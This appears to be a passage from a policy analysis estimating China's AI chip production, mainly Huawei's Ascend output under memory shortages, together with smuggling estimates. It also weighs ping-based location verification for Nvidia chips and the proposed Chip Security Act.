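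| Point in dispute | Reasons to start alone | Reasons to wait or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese output | China still depends on Western computing power (Center for AI Safety) | Chinese developers adapt to hardware shortages (Chatham House) |
| Value of location checks | They help trace smuggled chips (CNAS) | A check that owners can disable proves little (*The Closing Window*) |
| Buyers' reactions | Checks let officials approve more exports (Center for AI Safety) | Restrictions can push demand beyond Western rules (*The Open-Weight Paradox*) |
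| Use at home | A few frontier developers are a practical target (O'Gara and colleagues) | The bill before Congress covers only exported chips (Rehman) |
| Cost in a race | Location checks and inactive limits barely slow anyone | A state that slows down alone may fall behind (*The Closing Window*) |
| Chance that others join | A few allied governments control the supply chain (CNAS) | Beijing has denounced the American chip bills (Chow) |

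## How much computing power China's own chips supply

Huawei does not publish how many AI chips it makes, so analysts infer the number from the supply of whichever component limits production. In 2026 that component is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because Chinese factories could make more logic dies than Huawei has memory to pair with them. Epoch AI therefore estimates Huawei's output by adding up the HBM available from each source.

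### Huawei's output in 2026

Some of the memory comes from a stockpile of foreign HBM. The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. Between those dates, Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In total, Chinese firms got about 13 million foreign stacks. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. An Ascend 910B needs four stacks and a 910C needs eight, and Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of the chips fail during packaging, when the logic and memory are put on a common base. On those assumptions, the chips that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025 used about 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after packaging failures. Epoch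 AI raises this to 430,000 because it thinks smuggled memory met some of Huawei's needs in 2025, leaving more of the stockpile for 2026.

The stockpiled memory does not suit the newer Ascend 950DT, which needs HBM from smugglers or from China's own makers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT, which put the silicon wafers devoted to HBM at 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 and 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. It assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, and that Huawei gets three quarters of CXMT's HBM while other Chinese chip designers get the rest. On these assumptions, it estimates that CXMT's HBM supplies 240,000 chips. The estimate would be four times as high if CXMT had run at its year-end rate all year and the chips had appeared at once. Smuggled memory adds another 80,000 chips, but Epoch AI calls this figure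 highly speculative because it inferred the amount from unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung products.

The Ascend 950PR avoids the shortage by using slower memory. This memory is probably similar to the kind in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. Epoch AI relies on a press report that Huawei plans to ship 750,000 of these chips in 2026.

Epoch AI converts these units into H100-equivalents by comparing the chips' speed on 8-bit numbers, which makes each Ascend 950 equal to about half an H100. The 910C does not handle 8-bit numbers natively, so Epoch AI uses 16-bit numbers instead, which makes each 910C equal to nearly 0.8 of an H100. The last column of the table applies these rates to each row.

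| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Nvidia makes about 5.9 million chips in the same year. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei produces 0.88 million of the two firms' combined 23.88 million, or 3.7%. At the upper end of Epoch AI's range, Huawei's output is 6% of Nvidia's.

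About 43% of Huawei's total depends on foreign memory that it stockpiled or that smugglers brought in. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM come to only 120,000 H100-equivalents, about 0.5% of the combined output, and that may be too high for 2026. Counterpoint Research's *CXMT's blockbuster debut in Shanghai sets stage for next test* (2026) reported in July that CXMT was aiming to produce HBM from the end of the year. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that in late November no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet and Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. If none of the chips with Chinese HBM appeared until 2027, Huawei's share for 2026 would fall from 3.7% to 3.2%.

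Epoch AI notes that its total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, but the two figures are not fully independent, because half of the units in Epoch AI's total come from another report of Huawei's plans. Prices are better evidence that supply is short. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that sources told Reuters in September that Huawei had raised the price of a 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), an increase of 20% to 50% in two months. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, had raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%.

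### Google, Amazon and the other Chinese designers

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia leaves out other companies on both sides. In China, Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon, Hygon and several smaller firms also design AI chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that these firms have together supplied about 200,000 H100-equivalents, against 700,000 from Huawei. If their output stays in the same proportion to Huawei's in 2026, including them brings China's total for the year to about 1.14 million. But they compete with Huawei for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so some of their growth would reduce Huawei's output.

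Google's chips add more to the Western total. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped chips worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If we include only those two quarters of Google's chips, Chinese chips supply 1.14 million of about 27 million H100-equivalents, or 4.2%. A fourth quarter as large as the third would lower the share to 3.9%, and Amazon's chips would lower it further. The extra firms' effects on the share roughly cancel out, so about 4% is a fair figure for new chips in 2026.

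### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 differed by a factor of four. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 chips, Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000, and Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, used 400,000 as a middle case and 800,000 as an aggressive one.

Each Huawei 910C chip contains two dies, so confusing dies with finished chips, as people often do, overstates supply. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make as many as 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. That would be enough for at most 800,000 910Cs, and the same report said Huawei planned to finish about 600,000. Dies may also be stored for a year until memory is available. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more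 than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls and drew on them through 2024 and 2025.

Analysts also have to guess the yield, the proportion of dies that work. Larger dies have lower yields because each has more area in which a defect can fall. In an example from Epoch AI, a small phone processor has a yield of 70%, but a die of 800 square millimetres, about six times the area, would have a yield of only 12% at the same defect density. A modest error in the assumed defect density can therefore produce a large error in the estimated number of chips. Huawei reduced each of the two dies in its flagship chip from about 665 to 400 square millimetres between the 910C and the 950, probably to improve yield.

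The biggest disagreement over 2026 comes from different assumptions about memory. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected Chinese HBM to support only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in the following year, and concluded that without smuggling Huawei would make fewer chips than in 2025. Epoch AI projects that output will nearly double. Their estimates of Chinese HBM supply are close, and most of the difference comes from the 750,000 950PRs in Epoch AI's projection, which don't use it. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory and judged it unsuitable for leading language models or for serving them at large scale. Huawei found a way to make many more chips by reserving the 950PR for processing prompts, but half of them are suited to a narrower range of work.

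McGuire seems to have got the same figures wrong, attributing to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. But Patel and colleagues give nearly that range for 2026, assuming the chips use only Chinese memory.

These disputes have little effect on the world share. McGuire's middle case for 2026 is one million Huawei chips, which is under 3% of Nvidia's output, and the aggressive case is two million, or about 4%. The percentages are low because Nvidia makes several times as many chips and each does far more. Removing the memory shortage would make a much bigger difference. Patel and colleagues calculated that if Huawei had enough HBM for all the logic that Chinese factories could make, it could produce more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That would be about 4 million H100-equivalents and a share of nearly 15%. A one-sided regime can cover almost all new computing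 power today largely because a separate policy, the export controls on memory, keeps Chinese output down.

The comparison also depends on the unit. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI finds that Huawei's output rises from about 0.5% of Nvidia's to 1.4% when measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic. But McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's 910C performs about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100 in practice, compared with nearly 80% on paper.

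In September 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in sales within China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Nvidia cannot sell its best chips there, so Huawei could lead the Chinese market and still make about 4% of the world's new computing power. Sources told Wu of the *Financial Times* that Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise 60%, from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. Epoch AI expects the number of units to nearly double. Somewhat slower growth in revenue is plausible if many of the new chips are 950PRs, which have cheaper memory.

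### What could change by 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used up its foreign HBM and had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia. Even at the extremes of the estimates, Nvidia would make more than twenty times as much. The forecast may understate Huawei's output because it leaves out chips with slower memory, such as the 950PR, although Huawei's published plans include no later chips of this kind.

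In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Together, these produce a gap of nearly 200 times in total computing power. By 2028, the memory gap falls to about 11 times as Chinese production grows, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte widens to about 9 times because Nvidia's chips improve faster. The total gap is then about 100 times. American controls on chipmaking machines, which keep Chinese factories from making denser logic chips, would by then matter nearly as much as the controls on memory.

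Smuggled memory could improve Huawei's position. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. Smugglers attach the memory to processors too weak for data centres, because the American rule classifies a package by its processor. They ship the packages to Hong Kong, carry them over the border and melt the solder to recover the memory. Many of the memory stacks crack or warp on the way. The account depends heavily on anonymous dealers, and The Information says the full extent of the smuggling is unclear.

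Epoch AI tests an extreme case in which smugglers bring in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supply to Huawei in 2028. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considered smuggling on this scale implausible even at $15 a gigabyte, which would put the total cost above $40 billion. It is less plausible now because HBM prices have risen. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that the price of one unit of a recent type of HBM had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. If that unit is a 24-gigabyte stack, the new price is about $167 a gigabyte, and the same amount of memory would cost more than $400 billion.

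For 2030 Epoch AI makes a rougher calculation with optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory. It assumes that China processes 2 million memory wafers a month and devotes 30% of them to HBM, which would be eighteen times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. If Nvidia's output doubled each year after 2028, roughly the pace that Epoch AI expects from 2026 to 2028, it would reach 400 million and Huawei's share of the combined total would be 3% to 4%. If Nvidia's output instead stayed at its 2028 level of about 100 million, which is unlikely, Huawei's share would be 11% to 15%. Epoch AI also had to guess the specifications of a chip that Huawei has not described.

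### Where China's computing power comes from

One year's production understates the computing power Chinese developers can use, because they also have older chips, foreign chips and rented ones. ChinaTalk estimated the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, counting mostly chips sold or smuggled by the end of 2025.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
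| Legally imported chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

Chinese designs thus make up about half of the computing power inside China and a third of everything that Chinese developers can use. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the needs of Chinese AI services instead of chip counts, also put the total available to Chinese developers at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though its author says it involved a good deal of guesswork. The chips inside China total 1.8 million H100-equivalents, about 9% of the 20 million that leading designers had sold worldwide. Using customs records, Epoch AI similarly estimates that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China. The number of smuggled chips is less certain. Epoch AI's estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's,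 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

ChinaTalk's figures imply that Chinese-designed chips supply about 4.5% of the world's stock of AI computing power. This is more than twice the share implied by the Center for AI Safety's claim that China relies on the West for over 90% of its AI computing power. The Center may be counting Ascend chips with Taiwanese logic or Korean memory as dependent on the West, which is reasonable when discussing supply chains but not when discussing who can govern the chips.

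New rules would also miss most of the Western-designed chips already in China. The legal imports are nearly all A100s, A800s, H800s and H20s, which are too old for attestation through Fleet Intelligence, and the other chips were smuggled in. A one-sided regime could most easily reach the million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad, which are the largest item in the table. The biggest uncertainty in that estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The rented chips would pass a location check, so a rule about who may use them would need reports on customers or on use. ChinaTalk recommends making cloud companies identify their customers.

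Signal delay does not seem to prevent Chinese developers from training large models on chips rented abroad, although ChinaTalk cites it as a reason to doubt that they can. During training, the heavy data traffic runs between chips in the same data centre, and a developer in Beijing can wait a fraction of a second for a progress report from Johor. One reader of the ChinaTalk article suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad are a likelier obstacle.

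Legal imports could have grown much larger in 2026. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so the 900,000 that IAPS thought the licensing policy would allow would supply slightly more computing power than all the chips Huawei makes in 2026. But by the time Washington gave permission, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips instead, as the Associated Press reported in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Nvidia has now stopped selling H200s under licence, according to Faisal.

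McGuire argued that China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better chips. Beijing's reluctance to accept the more powerful H200 counts against this, unless it was holding out for Blackwell chips, which Congress is now close to barring. The reluctance fits better with a policy of accepting a shortage for some years to guarantee customers for Huawei. If that is Beijing's policy, the ungoverned share of China's computing power will rise even if Washington loosens its export rules.

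### Whether a small share is enough for one frontier model

A developer with 4% of the world's new chips might still have enough for a dangerous training run, so Huawei's output should also be compared with the largest clusters. McGuire put Colossus, the biggest AI data centre operating in late 2025, at about 275,000 H200s. Of Huawei's 2026 output, the 950PRs are poorly suited to training because their memory is slow. The other chips come to about 500,000 H100-equivalents according to their specifications, or about 380,000 if they all fall short by as much as the 910C does. Even at the lower figure, a single developer that received all of them could exceed Colossus by about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

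No developer is close to receiving them all. The largest reported plan is DeepSeek's, for at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, and equals about 81,000 H100-equivalents on paper, less than a third of Colossus's capacity. The world's largest data centre is now Colossus 2, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's own AI data centre in Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

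A developer can partly make up for a small cluster by running it for longer. DeepSeek's 81,000 H100-equivalents could in principle do as much arithmetic in a year as the original Colossus could in three and a half months. Longer runs can help a developer reach a fixed level of capability, but they aren't enough to keep up with the leaders, because the computing power in a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to McGuire. At that rate it would grow nearly eighteenfold from 2026 to 2028, while Huawei's output with Chinese HBM would grow about eightfold. China's own chips could therefore fall further behind the frontier while still supplying enough computing power to train more and more of the models that were once at the frontier.

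In September 2025 Huawei said it would build bigger clusters than anyone else. Its planned Atlas 950 SuperCluster would contain more than 500,000 chips and exceed the capacity of Colossus (zhangxinyue, 2025, TMTPost). On paper, 500,000 Ascend 950s equal about 250,000 H100s, roughly the size of Colossus at the end of 2025. But Huawei will make only about 320,000 of the 950DT version in 2026, so filling one such cluster from a year's production would also require 950PRs.

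Linking thousands of chips is hard. Nvidia connects groups of 72 chips so that any two in a group can exchange data at full speed, but it needs slower connections beyond each group. Huawei's new system joins 8,192 chips, but data travelling between distant chips must pass through several shared links, which can become congested. Epoch AI considers large systems Huawei's most competitive area, but notes that Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how well this one would perform at full size.

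The record of training on Ascend chips is mixed. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues say that using Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. Developers have trained some models on Chinese chips, including two notable ones in CNAS's count, which ended in early 2025. Still, The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek largely train their models on Nvidia chips and use more Chinese chips to run them. DeepSeek's planned cluster in Inner Mongolia is also for running models.

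Huawei's 950DT may change this. CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) cites Chinese brokers who report that several developers have confirmed the chip can support the training of models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters. Brokers have an interest in selling shares, however, and good test results do not show that the chip has trained a model. The brokers also do not expect Huawei to supply it in volume until the end of 2026 or early 2027.

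There is better evidence that the software will improve. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips* reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek is working closely with Huawei on the design of future chips. Epoch AI describes how similar cooperation helped Nvidia, whose engineers fixed faults that leading developers found by pushing its chips to their limits. Chinese developers are short of chips, so they have a strong reason to do the same for Huawei. Even with good software, very large training runs would be harder if China's domestic chips stayed scattered among many developers, as Epoch AI noted they were in 2025. Beijing could solve this problem by directing most of the best Ascends to one company, and could do so faster than Huawei can solve its memory shortage.

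## What location verification still achieves as Chinese chips improve

A location check on Nvidia's chips can only reduce the supply of smuggled Nvidia chips, which provide about a quarter of the computing power inside China by ChinaTalk's figures. It has no effect on Ascend chips. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how well it works against smugglers and what Chinese buyers can get in place of the smuggled chips they lose.

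### How a timed reply limits where a chip can be

The leading method is ping-based location verification. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. The server times the exchange and checks the signature. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, roughly two thirds of the speed of light in empty space. It has to travel out and back, so the chip's greatest possible distance from the server is the speed multiplied by half the delay:

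distance ≤ 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply that takes 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Johor, just across the strait. A reply from the Chinese mainland, more than 2,000 km away, would take at least 20 milliseconds, so a 10-millisecond reply shows that the chip isn't there. Even if the signal travelled at the full speed of light, the chip could be no more than 1,500 km away.

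Ordinary delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. Cables bend, routers hold messages up, and the chip needs a moment to sign. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is where it should be, but a slow reply proves little, because a permitted chip on a congested network can look like a chip in Shenzhen. For the same reason, the servers have to be fairly close to the data centres they check. Using several servers narrows the possible area, since the chip must lie within range of all of them.

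The IAPS paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that using signal delay to locate chips is less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and that it needs only software. It estimated that setting up such a system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already uses signal delay along with data from the server, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

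This fits Congressman Foster's account that Nvidia privately responded to talk of technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking*, 2026).

### What a check can tell an investigator

In their 2026 study *Tracking AI Chips*, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five kinds of method for locating chips: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS and pings. Feldgoise described the results in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?* The team assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others all failed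 on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated for each one what inspections and pings would cost and how many diverted chips they would detect. Inspections did not find more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. The scenarios all come from the same model, so their number is weaker evidence than it seems, but pings' advantage evidently doesn't depend on one favorable combination of assumptions. Because the comparison only measures chips found per dollar, pings could do better than inspections and still find few chips.

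Feldgoise expects pings to help by giving investigators leads and by making smugglers spend money to get round the checks, but thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling this would deter. Inspectors would still be useful for following up the leads. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has very few people to do this, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Many false alarms could therefore make the checks almost useless.

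False alarms might be manageable. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 280,000 chips to China in 2025 and that Nvidia sold roughly four million that year, which would mean about 7% of its chips were smuggled. If smuggled chips stopped reporting, and 1% of legitimately owned chips were silent at any time because of faults or maintenance, most silent chips would be smuggled ones. But some smugglers would do more to avoid detection than let their chips go silent, and chips still in boxes cannot answer pings.

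CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An extra 20 miles of fibre adds only a third of a millisecond to a signal's round trip. Pings are more than accurate enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to tell one data centre from its neighbour, or parts of Hong Kong from Shenzhen. A well-resourced adversary might also make a chip appear to be somewhere permitted. Like any location check, pings cannot show who is using a chip.

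These limits matter less for a check meant to find large smuggling rings than for one meant to account for every chip. A ring has to move thousands of chips to be worth much, and investigators need to notice only some of them to start looking into the exporter. But by then many of the chips will be in China, so the check mainly helps keep later shipments from being smuggled.

### How many chips smugglers move

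Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total from two kinds of evidence. The two should give about the same answer, because every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China.

From indictments and press investigations, Epoch AI produced a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents diverted through the end of 2025. It adjusted the reported total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of all diverted chips. Epoch AI based that rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and says the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

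For its resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each probably sold, then added an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer. It assumed that there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This gave a median of about 700,000. Combining the methods gave the median of 660,000. The table compares Epoch AI's results with earlier ones from CNAS and ChinaTalk, all in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

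| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | Based on CNAS | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three estimates aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk projected CNAS's 2024 figure forward, and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on CNAS's work. Epoch AI's combined range is narrower than the range from either of its two methods, partly because it averaged them. Some of the same chips probably appear in the evidence for both methods, so the true uncertainty may well be larger than the table shows.

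Much of the gap between Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates comes from the mix of chips. Epoch AI's total is about 23% higher by number of chips but 47% higher in computing power, because it thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, the generation after the H100. Its case list implies that a Blackwell B200 is worth about two and a half H100s in computing power.

Two alleged schemes make up nearly 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. In the other, the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at its sites. Megaspeed accounts for about 111,000 H100-equivalents in the list, though nobody has proved that the missing chips reached China.

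If these cases are typical, a location check can do some good without catching many small dealers. Nvidia's rule for neoclouds would apply to a company like Megaspeed, although Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when the rule takes effect, which chips it covers or what happens to an operator that refuses. The rule might not apply to a front company that buys servers and does not rent them out. Other routes into China may work differently. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, used Chinese government records and trade data to trace restricted chips to China through transshipment in Southeast Asia and through university purchases.

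### What it would be worth to stop half of the smuggling

If location checks stopped half of the smuggling that Epoch AI estimates for 2025, they would deny China 240,000 H100-equivalents a year, or about 27% of the 880,000 that Huawei is likely to make in 2026. Each tenth of the smuggling stopped would be equal to about 5% of Huawei's output. Across Epoch AI's range of estimates for 2025, stopping half would deny China the equivalent of between 11% and 73% of that output.

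The assumption that location verification would halve smuggled computing power is only illustrative, and it could be too high. Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only on Blackwell and newer chips. If Blackwells made up half of the chips smuggled in 2025, they accounted for about 70% of the smuggled computing power, so a check limited to them would have had to stop more than 70% of Blackwell smuggling to halve the total. Halving it would be easier if a software update extended attestation to older chips, and it will become easier over time because smugglers want the newest chips. Smuggling may also have fallen since 2025. Epoch AI notes that the authorities have disrupted several large operations.

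For training models, though, 27% probably understates these chips' value. Excluding the 950PRs, which are poorly suited to training, Huawei's 2026 output is about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The chips in this example would equal 48% of that, and they run Nvidia's more mature software. They would also nearly match Colossus, the largest AI data centre of late 2025, if one developer could gather them all.

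The checks would be worth the money even if they stopped very little smuggling. At the prices in the Megaspeed case, about $15,000 per H100-equivalent, stopping 1% of the smuggling in 2025 would have kept about $70 million of chips out of China. IAPS estimated that the system would cost under $1 million to run for several years. That estimate leaves out companies' spending on compliance and BIS's spending on investigations, but these would have to be very large to change the conclusion.

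### Why Huawei cannot replace the lost chips yet

A buyer who can no longer get smuggled Nvidia chips will look for Huawei's Ascends. But Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, so it cannot make more of its better chips to meet the extra demand. Replacing 240,000 H100-equivalents would take about 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. On Epoch AI's assumptions, those would need about 3 million stacks of memory, more than the 2.8 million left in Huawei's foreign stockpile at the beginning of 2026. Huawei already has customers for the chips it can make from that stockpile. The buyer can outbid another Chinese company for an Ascend, but China still loses the computing power.

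Huawei could perhaps make more 950PRs, but these would do little to replace smuggled chips for training. Smugglers could also bring in more memory instead of finished chips, and location checks don't track memory stacks.

Beijing could make up the loss much faster by accepting legal imports. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in late 2026, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports. In H100-equivalents, that is two and a half times what the checks would stop in this example. Beijing has been reluctant to let them in so far, but it might do so if losing smuggled chips caused a severe enough shortage. The checks would then have gained nothing in the short run.

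Chinese developers could also rent more chips abroad. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that American rules generally permitted this, though the Commerce Department has since issued new rules on remote access, which Nvidia says it is applying worldwide. A shift from smuggling to renting would not reduce what Chinese developers could do, but it would still be a gain, because their work would move onto chips in countries where a government can inspect the data centre, demand the customer's name or have the service cut off.

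Stopping smugglers will probably not lead Chinese developers to help Huawei improve much sooner. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that American permission to sell H200s did not appear to change China's push for its own chips. If access to good Nvidia chips does not slow that push, losing some smuggled ones will probably not speed it up much.

### How the value falls when memory is plentiful

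Once Huawei can get enough memory, it can fill some of the orders from buyers who have lost their smuggled chips. China's net loss is then the computing power that the checks stop and buyers cannot replace. If Huawei could replace half of the 240,000, the net loss would be 120,000.

Even if Ascends didn't replace any smuggled chips, the same number of smuggled chips would matter less as the supply of Ascends grew. The table compares 240,000 H100-equivalents with several estimates of Huawei's yearly output.

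| Huawei's output | H100-equivalents a year | 240,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Expected in 2026 | 880,000 | 27% |
| Projected for 2028, with Chinese memory only | 1 million | 24% |
| Possible in 2026 if memory were not scarce | 4 million | 6% |
| Projected for 2030, with optimistic assumptions | 12 to 18 million | 1% to 2% |

The value of location verification therefore need not fall much by 2028. It would fall steeply if Chinese factories solved the memory problem, because they already have spare capacity to make logic chips. The last row is probably too pessimistic about location checks, since a smuggled Nvidia chip in 2030 will be far more powerful than one from 2025. The loss to China would also remain larger for training than for other work as long as Nvidia's chips and software were better suited to training.

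Better Chinese chips don't make location checks less accurate, so a smuggled chip is as easy to find in 2030 as in 2026, but China loses less when one is found. Good Ascend chips would also reduce the demand for smuggling, so a fall in the number of missing chips in later years could mean either that the checks were working or that nobody needed to smuggle chips any more.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

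The Chip Security Act would make location checks a requirement under US law. A House committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June, the bill's sponsor offered a detailed later version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), as an addition to the House's annual defence bill.

Under Huizenga's text, any AI data-centre chip above the export-control threshold that goes abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" to show whether anyone had illegally diverted it. The Commerce Department could accept any of these:

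- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements from an American company, or another reliable one, that all its chips are accounted for
- pings from a trusted server
- another method that gives significant confidence that the chip has not gone to a forbidden destination

The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) judged in May that the cost to private companies would stay below the threshold federal law sets for mandates on the private sector.

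This gives the department more freedom than CSET's findings justify. Physical audits and pings met all four of CSET's criteria, but a company's own statement depends heavily on the company's honesty and record-keeping. To address this, Huizenga's text requires American companies that make such statements to certify that they keep continuous control of the chips. This may be enough for a large American cloud company, but it would be a poor substitute for pings at a small reseller in a country with a smuggling problem.

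The text would not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence that stops a chip from working outside permitted areas, or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware. These limits address much of the worry about remote disabling, but they leave the checks dependent on software that a capable state may be able to defeat.

The timetable is slow. The department would have 210 days after enactment to tell Congress which mechanisms it planned to use, 270 days to propose regulations, and a year to issue a final rule and impose the requirement. It would review possible improvements within two years, and could take two more years to require them. Rehman notes that the original bill of May 2025 allowed only 180 days for the basic requirement. If the president signed the measure in December 2026, checks would become compulsory by the end of 2027, and stronger ones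 might not arrive until the end of 2030. By then Huawei may have enough memory that smuggled chips matter much less.

Some of the wording also weakened between March and June. The version the House committee passed in March, as Rehman quotes it, called for a final rule that "includes" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is still in a permitted place. In Huizenga's text, the rule "may include" that duty. This matters because a chip that stops responding is the lead CSET hopes pings will provide, and it is of no use to BIS if nobody has to report it.

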